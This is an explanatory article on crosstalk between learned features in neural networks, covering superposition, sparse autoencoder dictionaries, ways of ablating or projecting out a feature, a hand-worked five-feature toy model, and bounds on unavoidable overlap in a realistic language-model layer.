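# Crosstalk between learned features in neural networks

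## Features as directions, and what removing one means

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Researchers often describe these lists as mixtures of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". Each feature has a value for how strongly the property is present. Crosstalk, which many papers call interference, is the part of a feature's measured value that comes from other features in the mixture.

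Crosstalk is mainly a problem for interpretability, where researchers try to explain what a network does in terms of its internal parts. In a common experiment, they find a feature, delete it and see how the output changes. If the deletion also disturbs other features, any of them may have caused the change.

### The additive model

The list of numbers that a layer produces for one input is its activation vector, h. (A language model has one for each token, a word or piece of a word.) A layer with 4,000 numbers gives a vector in a space of 4,000 dimensions. In the usual picture each feature i has its own direction in that space, a vector wᵢ, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value fᵢ:

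h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) popularized this picture in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They point out that the features can be complicated functions of the input. Only the last step, from feature values to activation vector, is a plain sum.

Many features, but not all, can be described as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists properties that researchers have found as directions, including the sentiment of film reviews, the state of the board in a model trained on Othello games, and the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It also lists exceptions, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in two language models. No single direction can capture a circle.

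### Reading one feature

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For vectors of length one, it equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The overlap between two feature directions of length one is their dot product.

The simplest way to read feature i is to take the dot product of its direction with the activation vector. A researcher can do this, and so can the next layer, because each of its neurons starts by taking a weighted sum of the incoming numbers. Putting the additive model in place of h gives

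wᵢ·h = fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ

The first term is the signal, the value being read out, and the sum is the crosstalk. Every other feature adds its value times its overlap with feature i, so a feature contributes nothing if its direction is orthogonal to wᵢ or if it is absent from the input.

Suppose the directions for "French" and "legal text" are 80 degrees apart. Their overlap is cos 80°, or about 0.17. An English contract with a French value of 0 and a legal value of 1 has a French readout of 0.17. A French contract with a value of 1 for both has a French readout of 1.17. From the French readout alone, it is impossible to tell the English contract from a text that is slightly French and not legal at all.

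With only two features, a better readout removes the error. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the direction a network uses to write a feature from the direction a reader uses to measure it. To avoid crosstalk, the reading direction for French must be orthogonal to the writing direction for legal text. In this example, tilting the French reading direction by 10 degrees and lengthening it by 1.5 percent is enough.

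When there are more features than dimensions, a linear readout of the full set always has some crosstalk. At least one feature direction is then a weighted sum of the others, so any linear readout that gives zero for all the others also gives zero for that feature.

The word crosstalk comes from electrical engineering, where it means an unwanted effect of one circuit's signal on another circuit. It passed into the theory of associative memories such as the Hopfield network, which stores many patterns in one shared set of connections. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) splits the input to each unit during recall into a retrieval signal and crosstalk from the other stored patterns, and the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) has the same "cross-talk term".

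### More features than dimensions

A space can have only as many mutually orthogonal directions as it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. Sparsity makes this overlap tolerable. Most features are absent from most inputs (few sentences are both French and about bridges), and an absent feature causes no crosstalk.

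*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features in a single dimension. The features point in opposite directions, so h = f₁ − f₂ and the overlap is −1. Each feature independently has the value 1 with probability p and is otherwise 0. The network reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h), where ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. This gives the right answer unless both features are present, in which case they cancel and both appear absent. If p is 5 percent, that happens on one input in 400. A network that stored only the first feature and always reported the second as absent would be wrong on one input in 20.

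The result in this example depends heavily on the readout. Without the ReLU, the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are.

In a large layer, many features are active at once, and their small contributions to crosstalk can add up. In a hypothetical example, 50 other features each have a value of 1 and an overlap of magnitude 0.02 with the feature of interest. If all the overlaps have the same sign, the crosstalk has a magnitude of 1, as large as the signal from a fully present feature. If the signs are random, the magnitude is typically about 0.14.

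Shi and colleagues note that superposition, or having more features than dimensions, guarantees only that at least one pair of features overlaps. For example, with four features in three dimensions, one can lie on the vertical axis while the other three share the horizontal plane, so the vertical feature has no crosstalk with the others.

### Neurons that respond to several things

A single neuron (one entry of the activation vector) that responds to several unrelated things is weak evidence of superposition by itself, though people often take it as a sign. If two features lie on orthogonal directions, each aligned with one neuron, and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, the first neuron's value becomes (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and the second's becomes (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still orthogonal, so a readout along either has no crosstalk.

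The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* illustrates why training might produce such a layout with a small network that multiplies two numbers, x and y. A natural method is to approximate (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and take the difference. A researcher who varied one number at a time would find neurons that respond to both x and y, even though the network has enough room to represent the two quantities separately. The post still predicts that superposition will explain a substantial fraction of the mixed neurons in real models, and says that there is no concrete demonstration of the alternative in a real model. To settle the matter for a given layer, one has to find the feature directions and then measure the angles between them.

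### Sparse autoencoders and their dictionaries

In a trained network nobody knows the feature directions in advance. The most common tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on activation vectors from one layer. It works in two steps. An encoder turns the activation vector h into a much longer list of values, z, most of which are zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation vector by adding up one learned direction for each nonzero value:

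h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + a constant

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and few nonzero values. The learned directions dᵢ form the dictionary, and researchers treat each as a candidate feature direction. The researcher chooses how many entries the dictionary has, so that number is not a count of the network's features. Shi and colleagues mention a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million entries, of which roughly 12 million are ever active.

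Papers often call such a dictionary a feature basis. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), for instance, uses one as an "approximately linear feature basis". In mathematics, a basis has exactly as many directions as the space has dimensions, and every vector is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. If a dictionary has more directions than dimensions, the same vector can be written in more than one way. For example, three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other add up to zero, so the values (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) describe the same vector. The tool selects the first description only because it is designed to favor few nonzero values.

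The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading an SAE as revealing a unique feature basis. Experiments in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) support this caution. Larger dictionaries contained features that smaller ones had missed, and a second autoencoder could often split a dictionary entry into interpretable parts.

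Calling the features a "basis" still implies that, in practice, one can read or change each entry without involving the rest. A clean feature basis in this sense would need directions that are orthogonal, or at least overlap too little to matter.

### Three ways to remove a feature

"Removing a feature" can mean at least three different operations, with different effects on the features that remain.

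**Setting a feature's value to zero** subtracts fᵢwᵢ from the activation vector and leaves the rest of the sum unchanged. In practice, the value and direction come from an SAE. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes subtracting fᵢwᵢ from the residual stream, the running activation vector that every layer of a language model reads from and adds to. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gets the same result by setting the value to zero inside the SAE and adding the SAE's original reconstruction error back to its output.

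Removing feature i leaves the values and directions of the other features unchanged, but it changes their readouts, because each loses the crosstalk that feature i contributed. The readout of feature i may not fall to zero, since the other features still contribute crosstalk to it. On inputs where feature i was absent, removing it changes nothing.

**Projecting out feature i's direction** subtracts (wᵢ·h)wᵢ, the whole component of the activation vector along wᵢ. By the formula above, that component contains both the signal and the crosstalk, so this also removes the part of every other feature that lies along wᵢ, even when feature i is absent. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies the projection at all 80 layers of a language model because later layers could otherwise add the removed component back.

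Projecting out one feature damages another by an amount that depends on how much their directions overlap. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, give the squared length of the second feature's direction after the projection as 1 − overlap², so the loss is about 3 percent at 80 degrees and total if the two directions are opposite. They tested the opposite case in a small network that squeezes 16 features into four dimensions. Projecting out feature B more than doubled the error on feature A, which points in the opposite direction, but scaling down only B's output left A's error unchanged.

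A skewed projection can remove one feature and spare another, as long as their directions do not lie on the same line. However, Samanta and colleagues prove that such a projection must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − overlap²). In a related approach, *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) builds on the standard method, which removes a concept with as little distortion as possible but takes no account of the model's main task. The paper adds the condition that the activations keep their statistical relation to that task.

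**Retraining the network without the feature** means removing it from the training data or the training objective and letting the weights adjust. The values, directions and readouts of all the other features can then change, and the additive formula with the old directions no longer predicts the result.

A second experiment by Samanta and colleagues shows directions moving in this way. After suppressing B's output, they trained the network further on only the other 15 outputs. When B was absent from the inputs, the average error on those outputs fell by more than a quarter, though some of that gain must come from letting the directions move, since they had been fixed until then. When B was still in the inputs, the length of its direction shrank from 0.2 to 0.0025, even though the training goal did not include B's output. B was statistically independent of the other features and could only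 disturb their readouts, so training reduced the disturbance by shrinking B's direction.

### Two readings of "everything depends on everything else"

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google expressed this idea in a well-known phrase, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). Their features are the input variables of a prediction system, not directions inside a network. They claim that if engineers remove one variable and retrain the system, its use of all the others may change, but they do not say by how much.

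People make the same claim about features inside a network, and it can mean two things. Literally, it means that changing any one feature alters the readout of every other, even if only slightly. The example of four features in three dimensions shows that counting dimensions does not prove this. But two features are unlikely to be at exactly 90 degrees to each other unless something in training favours it, so the literal claim is probably close to true of most large networks. It is not very informative, since an overlap of 0.0001 is enough to satisfy it.

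The practical claim is that these effects are large enough to change what the network does, or what a researcher concludes from an experiment. Whether they are depends on the size of the overlaps, how often the features occur together, whether many small contributions add up or cancel, and how much of the crosstalk the later layers filter out. A change in the output after a feature is removed is not enough to establish the claim without a comparison. *From Behavior to Mechanism* includes a simple one, which applies the same projection with a random direction in place of the feature's own.

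## Five features in two dimensions, worked by hand

We can work out by hand how each way of removing a feature affects the others when there are only five features in two dimensions. The example comes from Elhage and colleagues, who in 2022 trained many small networks of one simple design, known as a toy model. A toy model is useful because researchers choose the features and can read their directions off the trained weights.

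### The toy model

The network takes in a list of feature values, f, compresses it into a shorter activation vector, h, and produces an estimate of the original list:

h = Wf

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

W is a grid of weights in which each column is one feature's direction, so the first line is the additive model again. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives the simple readout of every feature. The network then adds each feature's bias, a constant, to its readout and applies a ReLU. The design is "tied", meaning the network writes and reads each feature along the same direction.

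The features in the artificial data are independent. Each is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between input and output, with more weight on features to which the researchers assigned more importance.

Elhage and colleagues gave one set of networks two dimensions and five features of differing importance. When the features were almost always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three, giving them directions of length zero. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

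Opposite pairs come before the pentagon because of the ReLU. When only one feature is present, the ReLU removes any negative crosstalk on the others, as in the earlier example of two features in one dimension. Without the ReLU, negative crosstalk does as much harm as positive, and storing more features than dimensions never helps. Four directions in a plane can avoid positive overlaps by pointing north, south, east and west. With five directions, the gaps between neighbors add up to 360 degrees, so at least one gap is 72 degrees or less, and the directions on either side of it have an overlap of at least cos 72°, or 0.309. Storing the fifth feature therefore causes positive crosstalk, which is worth accepting only if the features are sparse enough.

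In larger toy models, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, among other shapes. These small groups lie at right angles to each other, so a feature has crosstalk only with members of its own group. Elhage and colleagues warn that the shapes may be partly a quirk of the toy model, and Shi and colleagues point to a related model with a different training objective that favors one large group instead.

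### Setting one feature to zero

Features 1 to 5 are arranged in order around the pentagon. For now, every direction has a length of one and every feature has a bias of zero. Neighbors, such as 1 and 2, are 72 degrees apart and have an overlap of 0.309. Non-neighbors, such as 1 and 3, are 144 degrees apart and have an overlap of −0.809.

When only features 1 and 2 are active, each with a value of 1, the readout of feature 1 is its own value plus the crosstalk from feature 2, or 1 + 0.309. Feature 3 is absent, but its readout is −0.5, the sum of 0.309 from feature 2 and −0.809 from feature 1. The table lists all five readouts before the ReLU, along with the results of two kinds of removal.

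| | Features 1 and 2 on | Feature 1 set to zero | Direction 1 projected out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1.309 | 0.309 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 1.309 | 1 | 0.905 |
| Feature 3 | −0.5 | 0.309 | 0.559 |
| Feature 4 | −1.618 | −0.809 | −0.559 |
| Feature 5 | −0.5 | −0.809 | −0.905 |

Setting feature 1 to zero lowers the readout of feature 2 from 1.309 to 1, although feature 2's input value has not changed. The readout of feature 1 is still 0.309, because feature 2 contributes that much to it.

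Feature 3 changes in a more misleading way. Its output was zero because the ReLU removes −0.5, and it rises to 0.309 even though feature 3 was never in the input. The positive crosstalk from feature 2 was already present, but the larger negative crosstalk from feature 1 outweighed it. The only connection between features 1 and 3 is the angle between their directions, but a researcher who saw only the outputs might conclude that the network uses feature 1 to inhibit feature 3.

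These effects occur only when feature 1 is present. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) relies on this when it splits the same toy model into one part per column of W, on the reasoning that a column matters only when its feature is active, so deleting the other columns should barely change the output. In the pentagon with only feature 2 on, deleting column 1 changes only the output for feature 1, from a false reading of 0.309 to zero.

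### What a bias hides and what it costs

A bias of −0.309 lowers every readout by that amount. With features 1 and 2 on, the outputs are then 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which is exactly right. Setting feature 1 to zero now leaves features 1 and 3 at zero, because a bias can hide crosstalk in absent features. It can't do this for features that are present. Feature 2 still falls from 1 to 0.691, because the bias lowers its readout equally before and after the removal.

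The bias also weakens the true signal. Feature 2 on its own gives an output of 0.691 instead of 1, and any value below 0.309 becomes zero. Longer directions can restore part of the signal. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) calculates the best length and bias for a regular pentagon when exactly one feature is present at a time. The next table compares that solution with three simpler ones, using the squared error summed over the five outputs and averaged over these one-feature inputs.

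| Length | Bias | Output for a value of 1 | Output for a value of 0.5 | False output of a neighbor (value of 1) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.064 |
| 1 | −0.309 | 0.691 | 0.191 | 0 | 0.076 |
| 1.203 | −0.447 | 1 | 0.276 | 0 | 0.032 |
| 1.170 | −0.282 | 1.088 | 0.403 | 0.141 | 0.016 |

The solution in the last row lets some crosstalk through. A neighbor gives a false output only when the feature that is present has a value above about two thirds. A stronger bias would remove these false outputs too, but it would add more error to the true signal than it removed from the crosstalk.

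A network that stores only four features, at right angles or in opposite directions, and always outputs 0.1 for the fifth has an error of 0.057. The plain pentagon in the first row has a slightly higher error. On inputs of this kind, the combination of bias and extra length makes the fifth feature clearly worth storing.

The extra length increases crosstalk when two features are present together, which never happens in the data that Chen and colleagues assume. With features 1 and 2 both present, each reads 1.511 in their pentagon. Setting feature 1 to zero lowers the reading of feature 2 by 0.423, to 1.088, compared with a fall of 0.309 in the plain pentagon. This happens even though their network is the best at suppressing false readings of absent features. With only feature 2 present, features 1 and 3 each read 0.141, down from 0.309 in the plain pentagon.

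Small contributions from several features can also add up to more than a bias can cancel. Elhage and colleagues used this to attack networks by slightly changing many input features at once, choosing each change according to how that feature overlapped with the one they were targeting. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these attacks.

### Projecting out one direction

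Projecting out feature 1's direction lowers the readouts of other features even when feature 1 is absent, unlike setting feature 1 to zero. In the plain pentagon, with only feature 2 on, the projection lowers the readout of feature 2 from 1 to 1 − 0.309², or 0.905. With only feature 3 on, the readout of feature 3 drops from 1 to 1 − 0.809², or 0.345.

The overlap is squared, so its sign makes no difference. Training with a ReLU favors negative overlaps, which cause no error as long as only one feature is present at a time. In the pentagon, the negative overlaps are also the largest in magnitude. Removing feature 1's direction therefore takes the most from features 3 and 4, even though their crosstalk with feature 1 was usually harmless.

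Projection can also increase the crosstalk between the features that remain. All five directions now lie along a single line, and features 2 and 3 point the same way on it. When only feature 3 is on, the projection raises feature 2's reading from 0.309 to 0.559 and lowers feature 3's from 1 to 0.345, so a later layer that picked the feature with the highest reading would wrongly pick feature 2.

If all feature directions were orthogonal, a researcher could find one, project it out and look for the next in what was left. Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition rules out this procedure, even when the researcher has found a correct feature direction.

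### Retraining with four features

Suppose instead that we remove feature 1 from the data and retrain the network on the other four. According to Chen and colleagues, the best arrangement for four features is a square, with directions of length 1 and biases of zero. All four lengths shrink from 1.170, and all four biases rise from −0.282.

The angles change too. The remaining directions were at 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees, and neighboring directions have to end up 90 degrees apart. However the square is rotated, at least one direction must turn by 27 degrees or more. Features 2 and 5, which were on either side of feature 1, move closer together and become orthogonal. Features 2 and 4 end up exactly opposite each other, as do features 3 and 5.

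When only one feature is active at a time, the square makes no errors. Keeping the old pentagon for the same four features would leave an average error of about 0.015. Training fitted every direction, length and bias in the pentagon to all five features together, so the direction of feature 3, for example, depended on the other features. The biases suppressed crosstalk from neighboring features, and the extra length compensated for the biases. Without feature 1, the old settings are no longer the best ones for the other four.

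Elhage and colleagues observed this dependence in an experiment with five equally important features, each present 5 percent of the time. Making one feature rarer moved the other four directions in the best arrangement closer to it, and making it more common moved them away. Below a certain frequency, the pentagon abruptly collapsed into two pairs of opposite directions, leaving the rare feature without a direction.

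Retraining does not always reach the best arrangement. Elhage and colleagues had to train each of these networks several times and keep the best result, because training often got stuck. Chen and colleagues saw something similar with six features in two dimensions. A hexagon has an error of 0.048, compared with 0.069 for a pentagon that drops the sixth feature, yet they never saw a training run move from the pentagon to the hexagon. A network that loses a feature may likewise keep its old arrangement even when another would have a lower error.

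### Three features at 120 degrees

Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have overlaps of −0.5. Since no overlap is positive, the ReLU recovers any single feature exactly, at any value, without a bias. If features 1 and 2 are both on with a value of 1, however, each lowers the other's readout to 0.5. Setting feature 1 to zero then raises feature 2's readout to 1, whereas the same operation lowered it in the pentagon.

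When all three features are on with equal values, their directions add up to zero, so the activation vector is the same as when none is on. Shi and colleagues use this example to show that no later layer or analysis tool can use the activation vector to tell the two inputs apart.

With all three features on, every output is zero. Ablating feature 3 by setting it to zero raises the outputs of features 1 and 2 to 0.5, so removing one feature reveals two others that were already in the input.

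The regular pentagon has the same collision when all five features are on equally, but this is less common. If features are either on or off, and each is independently on 10 percent of the time, all three are on together in one of every 1,000 inputs and all five in one of every 100,000.

### What the toy model leaves out

Several research groups, including teams at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, reproduced parts of the 2022 results, so there is little doubt about how the toy model behaves. It is less clear how much of this behavior also occurs in larger networks. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur there, but were much less sure about the geometric shapes.

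Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same design at a much larger scale, with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active at a time. Narrow networks dropped some features, even though all were statistically identical, while wide networks stored every one. Both kinds stored more features than they had dimensions. A pentagon feature has four large overlaps, while a feature in these networks has many small ones. Guo and colleagues predicted the networks' errors by treating the crosstalk on each feature as random noise from these small overlaps, and the predictions matched the trained networks well.

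The features in the pentagon are also independent, while those in real data often occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that correlated features can lead a similar network to arrange its directions in a circle when it has very few dimensions, and in opposite pairs when it has more. The toy model only copies its input, but a language model computes new features from old ones over many layers, which can amplify crosstalk or filter it out in ways that a single ReLU cannot.

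Some indirect evidence suggests that language models use biases as the toy model does. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons with large input weights and strongly negative biases, the combination that the toy model predicts. In seven Pythia language models, this pattern was much more pronounced in the early layers. In those layers they also found neurons that respond to many unrelated phrases. No single neuron identified "social security" reliably, but the sum of three did so almost perfectly. The weights and biases alone do not show how much the underlying feature directions overlap, or how much removing one feature would change the outputs of the others.

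## How much overlap is unavoidable in a real layer

The overlaps in the pentagon are large because five features share only two dimensions. A layer of a language model has thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for angles much closer to 90 degrees, but it may also hold far more features per dimension. *Superposition Without Interference* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) uses a dictionary of realistic size, with 65,536 directions for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The model's activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions, so the dictionary has about 28 directions per dimension. The paper's sparse autoencoder uses 20 directions at a time.

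In the calculations below, d is the number of directions, m is the number of dimensions, and every direction has length one. They show how small the overlaps in a dictionary of this size could be. A trained dictionary may have larger overlaps, and Miller and colleagues found no tendency toward orthogonality unless training penalized overlap.

### The floor on total overlap

The overlaps between the directions form a d × d table called the Gram matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is wᵢ·wⱼ. The diagonal entries are all 1 because each direction has length one, and the other entries are the overlaps between different features.

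Shi and colleagues derive a minimum for these overlaps from the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches space along its principal axes. The eigenvalues add up to d, the sum of the diagonal entries. At most m of them are nonzero, because the directions have only m dimensions. Their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries in the matrix. When m numbers have a fixed sum, their squares add up to the least when the numbers are equal, so the squared entries add up to at least m × (d/m)², or d²/m. Subtracting the ones on the diagonal gives

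sum of squared overlaps ≥ d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m

The formula gives 7.5 for the pentagon, which reaches this minimum exactly. For the Gemma dictionary it gives about 1.8 million, spread over 4.3 billion entries, so the average squared overlap is at least 0.00042. The largest squared overlap can't be smaller than the average, so at least one pair must have an overlap of √0.00042 ≈ 0.0205 or more, positive or negative. This limit is the Welch bound, √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))). An overlap of 0.0205 corresponds to an angle of 88.8 degrees.

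It may be impossible for every pair's overlap to equal the Welch bound. For five directions in a plane, the bound is 0.612, but the largest overlap in the best arrangement is 0.809.

A network could still give some features a dimension each, with no overlap, but the rest would then have fewer dimensions to share. In the Gemma dictionary, an average feature's squared overlaps with all the others add up to at least (d − m)/m, or 27.4. If 1,000 features each took a whole dimension, the other 64,536 would share 1,304 dimensions, and the minimum for an average feature in that group would rise to 48.5.

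The unavoidable overlap for a typical pair hardly depends on d, the dictionary size that researchers choose. The Welch bound is 0.0147 with twice as many directions as dimensions and 0.0205 with 65,536 directions, and it never exceeds 1/√m, or 0.0208. The sum for each feature, however, grows in proportion to the number of directions.

### Random directions come close to the floor

Two random directions in m dimensions have an overlap that averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√m. For Gemma, that size is 1/48, or 0.0208, which is less than 2 percent above the floor. A network can therefore keep its typical overlap near the floor without arranging its features carefully.

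The largest overlap among random directions is well above the typical overlap because there are 2.1 billion pairs. Garg and colleagues use the standard bound that a given pair overlaps by more than μ with probability at most 2 exp(−mμ²/2). Summing this bound over all pairs shows that, with 99 percent probability, no pair overlaps by more than 0.153. Under a normal approximation, the largest overlap is about 0.13, or an angle of 82.5 degrees.

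The same bound explains why a space has room for exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions. As dimensions are added, the chance that two random directions overlap by more than a given limit shrinks exponentially, while the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of directions. If every overlap must stay below 0.2, which keeps all angles between 78 and 102 degrees, 2,304 dimensions have room for at least 7 billion directions. Doubling the number of dimensions raises that figure to about 7 × 10¹⁹. People often cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for this fact, but the lemma is a more general result about mapping a set of points into fewer dimensions while nearly preserving the distances between them.

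### What small overlaps add up to

Suppose 20 features are active, each with a value of 1 or −1 at random. Their contributions to the readout of any other feature partly cancel, leaving a typical sum of √20 × 0.0205, or about 0.09. If every overlap equaled the Welch bound and all contributions had the same sign, the sum would be 0.41.

With random directions, the worst case is much worse because some overlaps are several times larger than the typical one. For any given feature, the 20 others with the largest positive overlaps have an average overlap of about 0.077. If only those 20 were active, each with a value of 1, the crosstalk would be about 1.5, more than the signal from the feature itself. A random choice of 20 features would almost never produce this much crosstalk.

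When features have unequal values, typical crosstalk is about 1/48 of the square root of the sum of their squared values, so a few strong features can dominate it. If typical crosstalk is 0.09, a linear readout can distinguish only about ten levels between 0 and 1, and a feature with a value of 0.1 is hard to tell from an absent one.

Raising one feature's value by 1 changes each of the other 65,535 readouts by its overlap with that feature, typically 0.02. The squares of these changes add up to about 27. The square root of that sum gives their combined size, which is about five times the change to the feature we meant to move.

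Miller and colleagues study a simplified model that calculates its output from linear readouts. They prove an upper bound on the error in its output probabilities after a push. The part of the bound that comes from the push is proportional to this sum of squared overlaps. Small overlaps therefore guarantee little damage, though the damage can also be small when overlaps are large.

The factor of 27 mostly reflects the number of readouts. When the overlaps are at the floor, any change of length one to the activation vector, in any direction, produces changes in the 65,536 readouts whose squares sum to d/m, or 28.4. If the change is along a feature's direction, that feature's own readout contributes 1 to this sum and the other readouts contribute 27.4. A random vector of the same length that belongs to no feature would give the same total. Whether the disturbance matters depends on what later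 layers do with it.

### What a threshold removes

Most of the disturbance falls on absent features, and a later layer can ignore small readings. To see how much this helps, we compare the total squared error of four ways of estimating all 65,536 features when 20 are active with values of 1 or −1. The second and third rows use formulas from Shi and colleagues for uncorrelated features with mean zero and variance σ². Reading each feature along its own direction (a tied readout) has an error of at least σ²d(d − m)/m. The best possible linear readout (untied) has an error of at least σ²(d − m). Here σ² is 20/65,536, and we assume the overlaps are at the floor.

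| Method | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| Report zero for every feature | 20 |
| Tied linear readout | 549 |
| Best linear readout | 19.3 |
| Tied readout, with values between −0.5 and 0.5 set to zero | 0.16 |

The tied linear readout does far worse than outputting zero for every feature, because it adds a small error to each of more than 65,000 absent features. The threshold removes nearly all of these errors and leaves only the crosstalk on the 20 features that are present. With random directions, a normal approximation suggests that an absent feature would pass the threshold on roughly one input in 200.

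The best linear readout barely improves on reporting zero. At the floor, it uses the same directions as the tied readout and multiplies every reading by m/d, or 3.5 percent. This shrinks signal and crosstalk by the same factor, so present features are no easier to tell from absent ones. Sparsity does not help either linear readout relative to reporting zero, because all three errors are proportional to σ². It helps only when combined with a nonlinear step such as the threshold.

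A threshold also removes most of the effect of a small push. Pushing a feature by 1 moves the readouts of the 20 present features by about 0.02 each, so the summed square is 0.008 instead of the 27 it would be without the threshold. This protection fails for larger pushes. About 20 absent features pass the threshold when the pushed feature has a value of 5, and about 1,900 pass it at a value of 10. An experiment that pushes a feature far beyond its usual range can therefore cause much more crosstalk than normally occurs in the network.

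These estimates cover one reading of one activation vector, but small errors can grow when a network computes over several layers. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in superposition 2*, study a hand-built network in which many small circuits share the same neurons. The main errors arise when signals from active circuits leak into inactive ones and return to the active circuits as noise in the next layer. The largest errors first appear in the second layer, so testing a single layer would miss them.

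### Why nearly orthogonal pairs can still have unreadable sums

Keeping every pairwise overlap small does not guarantee that a network can read many features at once. In an extreme case, 2,305 directions in 2,304 dimensions are spread out so that every pair has an overlap of −1/2,304, which is within 0.03 degrees of a right angle. But the 2,305 directions add up to zero, so turning every feature on equally produces the same activation as turning none on, as with the three directions at 120 degrees.

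The number of dimensions a network needs therefore depends on k, the number of features active at once. Garg and colleagues prove that a number proportional to k² log d is enough for one fixed set of linear readouts to work for every combination of k active features, with values between −1 and 1 and an error of at most ε on each readout. If every overlap is smaller than ε/k, k features together cannot cause crosstalk of more than ε. Random directions meet that condition when the space has enough dimensions.

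They also prove that roughly k² dimensions are necessary, even when the reading directions differ from the feature directions. They start from the known result that a table of overlaps with ones on its diagonal must have a large entry off the diagonal if it comes from too few dimensions. They apply this to every sufficiently large subset of the features, so each subset contains a pair that interferes. A theorem about graphs then implies that some feature has at least 2k interfering partners. At least k of these interfere with the same sign, and when those k are active together, the crosstalk is too large.

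A threshold doesn't change this result, because in the worst case an absent feature's readout is as high as a present one's. The threshold in the table works well because few random sets of 20 features produce this case.

The k² rule describes how the required width grows, but not whether 2,304 dimensions are enough for this dictionary. For 20 active features and an error of 0.5, the formula for random directions gives more than 73,000 dimensions, which is not useful here because 65,536 would be enough to make every direction orthogonal. The lower bound has an unspecified constant and, for these numbers, applies only to errors above 0.78.

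Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, obtains a more useful estimate by asking for less. Vompa fixes one set of k active features, draws the directions at random, and asks how likely it is that every readout is accurate. The required width then grows in proportion to k instead of k². With no other noise, the chance that any readout is off by ε or more is at most

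2d × exp(−mε²/(2k))

For the Gemma numbers and an error of 0.5, this comes to about 7 percent, while the normal approximation gives about 0.5 percent. In Vompa's simulations, with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, a similar approximation closely matched the observed failure rates when failures were rare.

The two results are compatible because they guarantee different things. There are nearly 10⁷⁸ ways to choose 20 features out of 65,536, so a dictionary that works for 99.5 percent of them still fails for more than 10⁷⁵. Whether those failures matter in practice depends on which features occur together in real text, since those combinations are not random.

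A nonlinear method can handle every combination of active features with far fewer dimensions. Sparse optimization finds the feature values that reproduce the activation vector exactly with the smallest sum of absolute values. If the directions are known and suitably spread out, as random ones usually are, it recovers any k active features with a width proportional to k log(d/k). For the Gemma dictionary, k log(d/k) is about 162, but the required width is this number times an unspecified constant. The source of the advantage is easier to see in a simpler procedure called matching pursuit, which finds the feature with the strongest readout, subtracts that feature from the activation vector, and repeats. Each correct subtraction removes that feature's crosstalk from all the remaining readouts.

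A single neuron cannot do this, because it takes one weighted sum and applies one fixed function to it. Vompa points to a proof that transformers, the networks used in most language models, can carry out a related step-by-step procedure. If trained models do this, they could store features too densely for a linear readout or a standard sparse autoencoder to recover. The proof shows that this is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

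### Why training may leave overlap that it could remove

The floor applies only when there are more directions than dimensions. Otherwise, every feature could have its own orthogonal direction, but training puts little pressure on the directions to be exactly orthogonal. If two features overlap by c and only the first is present, with a value of 1, the readout of the second is wrong by c and the squared error is c². At an overlap of 0.02, the squared error is 0.0004, and halving the overlap would reduce it by only 0.0003. The pressure weakens as the directions approach a right angle, and directions that start out random are already close to one.

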